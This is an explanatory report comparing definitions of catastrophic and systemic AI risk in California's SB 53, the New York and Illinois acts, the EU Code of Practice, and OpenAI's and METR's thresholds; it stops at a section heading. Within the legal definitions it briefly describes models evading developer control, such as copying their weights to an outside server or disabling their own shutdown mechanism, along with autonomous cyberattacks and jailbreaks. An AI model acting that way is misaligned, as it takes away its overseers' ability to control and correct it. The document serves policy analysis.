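# Catastrophic AI risk defined by size of harm in law and by type of attacker in developers' thresholds

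## What are the two ways of defining catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the danger that an advanced AI model could contribute to very large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Legislators and the companies that build these models worry about much the same events, but their laws and safety policies define the risk differently, which affects what a company has to measure and when it has to act.

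California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. It covers the risk that a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, whoever the attacker is (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). OpenAI defines its threshold by the type of person a model might help. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The threshold doesn't specify a number of victims.

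SB 53 uses an outcome-based definition, which identifies a risk by how much harm could result. Its harm figure is the number of casualties or the amount of damage specified in the definition. OpenAI uses an actor-based threshold, which is the point at which a model would give a specified kind of person or group a specified kind of help. The terms also vary. California law and New York's amended RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk", while EU law uses "systemic risk". OpenAI (2023) used "catastrophic risks" in its first framework and has since switched to "severe harm".

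### The basic terms

The simplest measure of risk multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. Suppose that each year a model steering warehouse robots has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that injures 5 people, and a model running a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one that injures 500. Both average half an injury a year, so by this measure the risks are equal. Only the chemical plant accident could reach SB 53's harm figure, because that figure applies to severity alone. The statute sets no number for likelihood. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", and whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is material is left to judgement.

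A capability is something a model can do, or help someone do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. One example is finding a security flaw that a program's makers missed. A capability is not in itself a harm, because a defender can use this one to repair the program and an attacker can use it to break in.

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with a model than with the other means they have. For example, 100 people with some laboratory training might attempt a difficult but harmless procedure. If 2 succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 12 succeed when they can also consult the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If 12 had succeeded without the model, the uplift would be zero, however expert the model's answers looked. OpenAI worried about "novice uplift", which Fortune (2025) described as people with limited scientific knowledge becoming able to make dangerous weapons.

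The measurement depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares the help its models give with what someone could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't judge a new model harmless merely because last year's model was nearly as helpful. SB 53 similarly excludes the risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model.

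A threshold is the level at which a developer's obligations change. OpenAI has two in each field it tracks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that the biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the imagined trial, 12 people in 100 succeeded with the model, and the threshold's wording doesn't settle whether that is enough to meet it.

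A mitigation makes harm less likely or less severe once the capability exists. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behaviour) from theft. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before outside release. A model above a threshold can therefore pose little remaining risk if the safeguards work.

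### Which harms matter, and when to act

A harm threshold separates harms grave enough for a special law from those that ordinary law can handle. Setting it is a political choice, and California's changed while the bill was before the Legislature. An early California Assembly committee analysis puts it at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The enacted version lowered the number of people to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The bill also originally had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities", which legislators merged into "catastrophic risk", according to a later Assembly analysis.

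An engineer cannot use a harm figure alone to decide whether a model in training needs stronger safeguards, because nobody can run an experiment in which 50 people might die. To apply the figure in advance, a developer needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, and each step requires its own assumptions. A capability threshold is easier to apply because testers can look for the capability before anyone gets hurt.

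OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 illustrates this. After tests and expert assessments, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, placed the model at that level and called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI based the finding on Astra's ability to discover unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. The finding did not require an estimate of casualties. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, and kept the protections built for Astra.

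The Astra case also shows that "actor-based" fits some of OpenAI's thresholds better than others. The Critical level in cybersecurity does not refer to novices or experts, and a model can reach it by acting alone. OpenAI's framework also includes a harm figure, in a footnote under which harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company uses that figure to choose which capabilities to track, then sets the thresholds by describing capabilities.

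SB 53 combines the two methods. It defines how much harm counts as catastrophic, and it requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American and international rules commonly require both a safety framework for a set of severe harms and an assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California lets companies design their own risk practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the job of checking their claims.

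A developer's thresholds may not match the harms the law covers, though the arrangement assumes they do. For example, a novice could make a known poison with a model's help and injure ten people. This would show the capability described in OpenAI's High threshold, but the harm would be well below the minimum in California's law.

### Which developers the laws cover

Which companies these laws cover depends on the amount of computation used to train a model, not on the harm figure. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training begins.

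SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Legislators raised this threshold from $100 million in response to opposition to the bill.

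Only large frontier developers, those above the revenue line, have to write a frontier AI framework, the document in which a company sets out its thresholds and mitigations. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model above the compute line must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish basic facts about each new model, but it does not have to define a threshold for catastrophic risk.

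The EU sets its line at 10^25 operations, ten times lower than California's, and has no revenue test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its guide to the laws that the European AI Office can exempt a model above the line or bring in a model below it, so the figure only creates a presumption that a model carries systemic risk. New York and Illinois follow California's scope, according to METR. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that New York's test is based on spending $100 million or more on compute, but it was written before New York amended its bill.

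Compute is a rough proxy for danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training could also produce dangerous capabilities below that threshold.

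California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, with the first recommendation due by 1 January 2027. The compute and revenue thresholds in those definitions will therefore be reviewed regularly. The requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so its figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless legislators decide on their own to change them.

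### From voluntary frameworks to binding law

Developers had written thresholds before legislators wrote harm figures into SB 53. According to the statute's findings, the major companies had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 dropped both requirements and built on the documents companies were already producing.

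| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit | Voluntary |
| April 2025 | OpenAI issues version 2, with the novice threshold | Voluntary |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary means of meeting binding duties |
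| 2 August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models begin | Binding |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Binding once in force |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Binding |
| 2 August 2026 | The European AI Office gains its enforcement powers | Binding |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | Binding |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin | Binding |

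Developers' thresholds are only partly voluntary after 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety and security part of the EU Code, which explains how a company can comply with the AI Act. Meta declined, and METR notes that a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. In California, a large developer still chooses its own thresholds, but the law requires it to follow them once they are in its framework.

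### Changes since October 2026

The definitions appear to have stayed the same through November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way, but Help Net Security's late-October account of Terra still used the April 2025 thresholds.

California may change its approach in 2027. In mid-November, Newsom's administration released recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Models would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety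 incident instead of 15 days. The proposals it lists would not change the harm figures.

One proposal would let California officials order the immediate shutdown of a model. They could do so on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would be based on predicted harm, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards. None of the proposals is binding until the Legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes a bill. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January.

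OpenAI has suggested common standards under which every developer must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability levels, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The levels would be measured mainly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. A perplexity threshold is a different kind of threshold because it specifies neither an attacker nor an amount of harm. It would also be hard to apply across companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' values are difficult to compare, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

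## What counts as a catastrophic risk under US state law?

California defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c) of its Business and Professions Code, and New York and Illinois later copied that definition almost word for word.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm, which must arise from a single incident and exceed one of the two harm figures, 50 people or $1 billion. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or one of several crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

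The codified section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines 12 terms, including "frontier model", "deploy" and "property". It does not define "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level" or "cyberattack". Courts would have to decide what those terms mean if the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act, brought a case that depended on them. A closing provision requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the broader of two plausible readings.

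### Likelihood and causation

"Foreseeable" could mean what the developer actually predicted or what a competent developer would have predicted. The second is the usual legal meaning, and it suits the act better, because under the first a company could keep a risk from counting as foreseeable by never testing for it.

"Material" is harder to interpret because it could describe probability alone or probability weighed against severity. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people. The probability is small, but the risk averages 100 deaths a year, which few people would call immaterial. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly defined "critical risk" with the phrase "foreseeable and non-trivial", which suggests a lower bar than "material".

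To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. The list of activities also includes "development" and "use", which cover a model that never leaves the company, and "storage", which covers one whose weights are stolen from a server.

The developer's activity need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so it doesn't have to be the sole cause or even the main one. It is unclear how large its contribution must be. Suppose a group of trained chemists trying to make a nerve agent keeps failing at one step until a model shows them the fault. The contribution is plainly material if they would never have found the fault themselves, but this is much less clear if they would have found it a week later.

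The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted harm inflicted by another person as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it. The person's conduct also had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. Neither the amended act nor SB 53 has this test, but the amended act still lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible.

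### Counting people, money and incidents

The threshold of more than 50 people most naturally covers deaths and serious injuries combined, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet it. In the September 2025 edition of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortened this to "more than 50 deaths", which is narrower than the statute. The victims don't have to be in California.

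"Serious injury" in SB 53 might include lasting psychological harm. The law uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere, so a court could infer that "serious injury" was meant to cover more. It could equally conclude that the drafters carelessly used different phrases for the same thing.

The dollar threshold applies to "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. A wrecked power station counts, and destroyed data and stolen bank balances most likely do too. The property can belong to anyone, so if a model ruined its own developer's data centre, the damage could meet the threshold. Medical bills and lost wages don't fit the phrase well.

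Under Section 22757.16, a fall in the value of equity, meaning shares or other ownership stakes in a company, does not count as damage to or loss of property. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of equipment and data, and the victim's market value then fell by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count. Without this rule, a fall in share price could make a moderate attack legally catastrophic. The rule refers to lost value, so it is unclear whether shares that a model stole would count.

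The harm must arise from "a single incident". In July 2025, the bill referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but the enacted text keeps only "single incident". If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over six months, it would take $2 billion through one scheme. A developer could argue that this was 1,000 incidents, each far below the damage threshold, and cite the deleted words as evidence that legislators meant to exclude such a scheme. If somebody releases a pathogen once and it spreads for months, the harm is easier to treat as one incident because it all has one starting point.

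The definition is also grammatically ambiguous. "Arising from a single incident" comes straight after the property figure, so a strict reader could apply it to that figure alone. The list of model conduct would then also apply only to property damage, and any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would be catastrophic, whatever the model had done. That reading would make the list nearly pointless, so the phrase almost certainly applies to both figures.

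### What the model has to do

The definition depends on both the outcome and how the model contributed to it. For example, sixty deaths count if the model helped make the nerve agent that caused them, but not if it gave 60 patients a fatal wrong dose of a medicine.

The weapons branch covers "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing any of the four kinds of weapon. The text doesn't specify who receives the assistance, so it covers help to a novice as well as to a foreign state's weapons laboratory. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, by contrast, refers specifically to novices.

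The wording covers advice to both novices and specialists, but the recipient still affects causation. Expert-level advice can determine whether a novice manages to make a weapon, while a laboratory of specialists may gain nothing from it, and the developer can then argue that its model did not materially contribute. Material contribution is therefore easier to show when the recipient is a novice.

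The meaning of "expert-level" help is also uncertain. It could mean advice as good as a specialist would give, or advice good enough to be useful to a specialist. A clear explanation of standard laboratory technique might meet the first definition but not the second. The phrase doesn't include a comparison with other sources of help, so it doesn't measure uplift. The exclusion for public information is the closest thing to a baseline.

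The second branch covers conduct by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. If a person approves each step of an attack, that is meaningful supervision, and the attack falls outside this branch. Giving one instruction and then leaving the model to run overnight probably isn't meaningful supervision. Many real cases will fall between these two, such as an attacker who checks on an agent (a model that acts through software tools) twice a day and changes its targets.

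The comparison with human crimes is hard to apply because murder and theft depend on what the person intended, and the act has no rule for deciding what a model intended. A court might look at the goal the model was pursuing, or ask whether a human who behaved the same way would be presumed to have intended it. This problem doesn't arise for a cyberattack, which doesn't have to match a crime on the list.

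The third branch, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", requires no crime. A model that copied its weights to an outside server or disabled its own shutdown mechanism would fit most readings. It is less certain whether ignoring a single instruction counts as evasion. The harm figure still applies, so an escaped model that could not plausibly hurt anyone does not pose a catastrophic risk.

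### The exclusions

The definition excludes three kinds of risk that would otherwise meet it. The first is risk from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form". The exclusion applies if a model repeats a recipe from a chemistry textbook. It is less certain to apply if a model combines findings from 40 papers and explains why a particular user's attempt failed. Every fact may be public, but the combined and tailored answer isn't, and the word "form" suggests that this matters. The exclusion also covers only information that a model outputs, so it would not help a developer whose model carried out an attack itself.

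The next exclusion covers only lawful activity of the federal government. Separately, California's act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

The last exclusion covers harm from a frontier model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, a model might write a delivery company's messages to customers while a fault in separate routing software crashes the vans. The exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it makes clear that a developer isn't responsible for a whole product merely because the product contains its model.

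SB 53 repeats the definition, with the same exclusions, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report dangers, but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a catastrophic risk from one of the developer's models that is below the 10^26 compute threshold used in the rest of the act.

### Where the figures came from

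The first attempt at a definition, in an early version of SB 1047, was closer to what developers do now. The bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "hazardous capability". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, this meant a capability to enable certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model. The bill combined this test of uplift with a minimum size of harm, either mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage.

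By the time the bill passed, its term had become "critical harm". ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists a weapon used to cause mass casualties as the first such harm. The bill put no number on "mass casualties". The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech describes two other kinds of critical harm, which are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives instructions for, and unsupervised acts by a model that would be criminal if a human did them. The bill also had a general category, absent from SB 53, for other grave harms of comparable severity.

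The causal wording also changed, from "cause or materially enable" in AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* to "materially contribute" in SB 53. The newer wording is arguably easier to satisfy, because enabling something suggests that it could not have happened otherwise, while contributing to it only means playing a part.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the model does |
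|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 and vetoed | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; unsupervised criminal acts; comparable grave harms |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | Weapons; crimes without meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion, to rights in money or property | Expert-level help with weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
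| SB 53 as enacted, RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, to property | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattack or listed crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading control |

The July draft of SB 53 defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of four things, and separately defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of large harm from an incident involving such a capability. In September, legislators moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk and reworded it so that the incident has to involve a model "doing" one of the things listed. They also removed assisting a cyberattack from the list, changed "limited human intervention" to no meaningful oversight, and replaced a broader reference to serious or violent felonies with murder and assault.

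The Assembly committee listed this merger among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with the exclusions for public information, federal activity and lost equity value. The committee did not list the cut from 100 people to 50, which broadens the bill by letting smaller incidents count. The cut may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for the narrower list of conduct, but that is a guess.

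No legislative reason is known for choosing 50 people, 100 people or $1 billion, and the act's findings do not explain the figures. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that SB 53 would turn developers' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field, but neither aim requires a particular number. There was also little time to discuss the change. The amended text is dated 5 September, and the committee reheard the bill on 11 September because the Assembly had amended it so heavily on the floor. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each.

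### New York and Illinois adopt California's wording

New York's threshold for the number of victims appears to have fallen from 100 people to "more than fifty" as a by-product of adopting California's text. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to clarify it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her stated objection was to vagueness, not the number of victims. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The law firm describes them as bringing the act into line with California's.

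The change widened New York's law in some ways and narrowed it in others. An incident that injures 60 people can now count, which it could not before, and the new text adds evasion of control, which was not a separate branch of "critical harm". But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires expert-level assistance with a weapon, while the original covered any help that materially enabled a weapon's creation or use. The original also covered autonomous conduct amounting to any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended act uses California's short list of crimes instead, so arson by a model in charge of industrial machinery would count only if it also amounted to one of the listed crimes. The amended act also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which the original did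 not.

Illinois adopted California's figures, three branches of conduct and exclusions in section 5 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The rule on lost equity value appears in section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier print of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as a common regulatory template. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a response to inaction in Congress.

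Because California, New York and Illinois share a definition, developers can carry out one assessment for all three. The states also share the definition's open questions, such as what "single incident" means. If a California court decided that question, judges in New York and Illinois would not have to follow the ruling, but they would probably take it seriously because they would be interpreting the same words.

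### Who can change the definition

Only the legislatures can change the figures. The California Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which models and developers fall under the act, not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The department must consider, for instance, whether a company can tell before training starts if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow.

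The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. This could have changed which companies the law covers, but not its harm figures. Legislators removed the power. The Department of Technology can recommend legislation on the law's scope but cannot make rules about it, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*.

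New York gave more discretion to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services. The office may adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The section doesn't expressly give it power over definitions. The office could probably issue a rule explaining how it understands "material" or "serious injury", since it must interpret both terms to apply the act. But a court would likely strike down a rule that lowered the threshold from 50 people to 20, because it would contradict the statute. From 1 January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the article. Unlike California's review, this report can cover every definition in the law, including that of catastrophic risk.

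Illinois follows New York here. Its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must report each year, starting by 1 January 2029, and can recommend updates to any part of the act. A separate Illinois bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (SB 3312), would have directed the state's Department of Innovation and Technology to review definitions and standards, but the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee in May 2026.

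## How does the EU Code of Practice define systemic risk without a casualty figure?

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold like California's 50 people or $1 billion. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on a model. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

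The standard also rises whenever a better model appears, because high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. On a literal reading, an unchanged model could stop counting as having high-impact capabilities once newer models overtook it, even if it could still help someone make a poison.

It is hard to test a model against words such as "significant" and "at scale", so the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives providers a procedure for identifying, analysing and limiting systemic risks. "Provider" is the act's term for a company that puts a model on the market. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the Code an adequate voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

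Appendix 1.2 of the Code lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, which repeat the act's wording, and six contributing ones. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities or reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few actors or events cause disproportionate damage. The Code doesn't score these contributing characteristics or require a minimum number of them. The release of an engineered virus would have nearly all of them. A chatbot that slowly worsened its users' anxiety could still qualify, mostly because of its reach.

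Where the appendix is unclear, providers must interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm. A provider could reasonably argue that a fault that could hurt at most ten people is not systemic, but that argument would depend on what "significant" means.

### The four risks that every provider must assess

Providers must search for systemic risks across all five areas of harm in the act. The Code's examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy and animal welfare. Every provider must also assess the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4, regardless of what else it finds.

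| Specified risk | What could happen | Who might cause it | How the Code describes scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attacks or accidents | Malicious actors who face lower barriers, or anyone involved in an accident | An increase in the potential impact |
| Loss of control | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No attacker needed | No measure |
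| Cyber offence | Sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Malicious actors who face lower barriers | Large-scale attacks, or an increase in the potential impact |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour | Not specified | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

Under the weapons and cyber entries, a model can create the risk either by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. If ten groups in the world can make a certain weapon and a model raises that number to 500, it has lowered the barriers, even if no single attack would be worse than before. If the model instead shows one of the original ten how to injure 2,000 people rather than 20, it has increased the potential impact without changing the barriers.

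OpenAI's novice threshold in biology matches only the test about barriers. Under the Code, an assessment of weapons risk has to consider skilled attackers as well as beginners, because the glossary treats whatever follows the word "including" as a minimum. The Code doesn't specify how large a change is "significant", and a provider could defend quite different answers.

### From a scenario to a decision

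Under Measure 2.2, the provider writes "appropriate" scenarios in which a systemic risk might materialise, and decides how many to write and in how much detail. For biological weapons, one scenario might involve a biology student working alone with a public chatbot, and another a trained team that has stolen the model's weights.

The Code doesn't expressly require a scenario to name an attacker, but its testing rules assume that misuse scenarios do. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the attackers in the scenario could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing requests, the evaluators need to be able to do the same, or the test will underestimate the danger.

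Measure 3.3 then requires a risk model. In the student's case, the provider would break the attempt into stages and assess how much the AI model helps at each one. The evidence can include past incidents, expert interviews and uplift studies with human participants. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), in its risk modelling Anthropic maps actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model is approaching one of the company's capability thresholds.

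The Code addresses the size of the harm in Measure 3.4, which requires the provider to estimate both probability and severity, in words or numbers. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact, and a matrix of "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage". These placeholders are the closest the chapter comes to a harm figure. It uses a number of deaths only in its rules on reporting serious incidents, where a single death is enough to require a report.

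Two providers could therefore assess equally dangerous models and produce results that nobody can compare. One might write "unlikely, high impact", while the other might estimate a yearly probability of 0.1% to 1% and damage of €1 billion to €10 billion, which gives an expected loss of €1 million to €100 million a year. The Code permits both formats, but it requires "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, so a provider may find it harder to justify verbal ratings alone as numerical methods improve.

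Under Measure 4.1, the provider must define systemic risk tiers for each of the four specified risks in terms of what the model can do. It may also include other measures, including the risk estimate. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For any other systemic risk, the provider can use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit that risk.

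When the provider compares its model with the tiers, it must leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose a provider sets a tier at 70% on a test of laboratory knowledge, and its model scores 64%. If better prompting has usually added ten points to such scores within a few months, a provider using a sensible margin would treat the tier as already reached.

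Reaching a tier doesn't automatically stop a release, but it calls for the safeguards the provider's framework describes for that tier. Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue to develop, use or sell the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment. It must do the same if it can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable.

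### METR's example of a tier

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer, provides sample tiers, which the Code doesn't. Its tier for chemical and biological weapons applies when a model's expert-level, interactive guidance significantly raises the chances of success for non-experts trying to develop, acquire or use weapons "capable of causing mass casualties (>100 deaths)". The Code doesn't prescribe this wording. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

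The tier combines an actor with a harm figure of 100 deaths, but the proposed test uses biological benchmark scores rather than measuring either directly. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached an equivalent threshold. Under the test, any model with similar scores is presumed to have reached the tier too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study of uplift, shows otherwise. The death figure only determines which weapons are serious enough to count.

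METR's figure differs from the one in California's SB 53. A weapon that could kill at most 60 people would fall below METR's tier, but an incident involving it could exceed SB 53's harm figure. METR kept its number in the November 2025 version, which draws on both SB 53 and the Code.

METR justifies the tier by arguing that making such weapons currently takes specialised knowledge, practical skill and substantial resources, and that a model at this level could pass the expertise to people who lack it. The template leaves out radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because a model can't overcome the difficulty of obtaining the material. The Code's specified risk includes both, so a provider that copied the tier would still have to explain why those risks were acceptable.

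METR sets safeguards for this tier. Before development begins, the developer needs independent assurance that its security would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before release, it must check the identity of users who want advanced chemistry or biology help, monitor for misuse and filter dangerous answers. It must also verify that thousands of hours of adversarial testing have not uncovered a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on all kinds of requests. The developer could not release a model at this level with open weights.

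A company whose model has already reached the tier must define a higher one, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. METR suggests a tier at which a model could help experts perform at a level comparable to leading state weapons programmes. As models improve, this rule leads providers to focus less on novices and more on experts, although the Code names neither group.

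METR's cyber tiers, by contrast, specify neither an attacker nor an amount of damage. The lower tier applies when a model can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. In practice, the model would have to solve half of a set of hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. A higher tier raises the time to 40 hours. For harmful manipulation, METR left the tier blank in its August 2025 version and told developers to define a measurable one. Manipulation is a specified risk, so a provider can't avoid the difficulty of defining a measurable tier by choosing another kind of criterion.

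### Who decides what is acceptable

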